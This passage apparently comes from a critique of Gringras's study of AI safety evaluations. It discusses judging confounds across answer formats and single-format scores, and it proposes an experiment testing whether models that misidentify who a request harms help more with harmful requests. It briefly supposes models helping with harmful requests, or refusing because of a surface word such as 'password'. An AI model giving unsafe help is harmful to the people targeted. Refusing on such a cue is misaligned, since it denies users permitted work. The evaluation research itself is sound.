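The same judge should score all four cells. An experimenter could write out each fixed answer as a sentence, so that "against" becomes "This request asks for help against Rosa". People could also check a sample from each cell. This would reduce the confound in Gringras's study, although short, standard sentences might still be easier for the judge to score than free text.

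Gringras recommends that every safety evaluation report both multiple-choice and open-ended scores, and notes that neither the EU's AI Act nor draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST requires this. He calls a score from only one format uninterpretable, which seems too strong. The score still describes how the model behaves in that format, which may be enough if people will use the model that way.

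The sixth step is especially important because the link between tests of concepts and safety is an inference. None of these studies measured whether models that fail tests of concepts or relations behave less safely. A model that confuses who would gain from a request with who would lose might help the wrong person, but it could also refuse harmful requests for some other reason, such as the word "password". A model could also classify every request correctly and still help with the harmful ones.

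An experimenter could measure the link between misunderstanding and unsafe help by giving many models the same set of requests and, in separate conversations, asking them who each request would harm. If misunderstanding causes unsafe help, models should help with harmful requests more often when they have misidentified who would be harmed. Difficult wording could produce the same association, so the comparison should be made across models on the same requests. It should also account for each model's overall tendency to refuse, because a generally permissive model could produce the association too.
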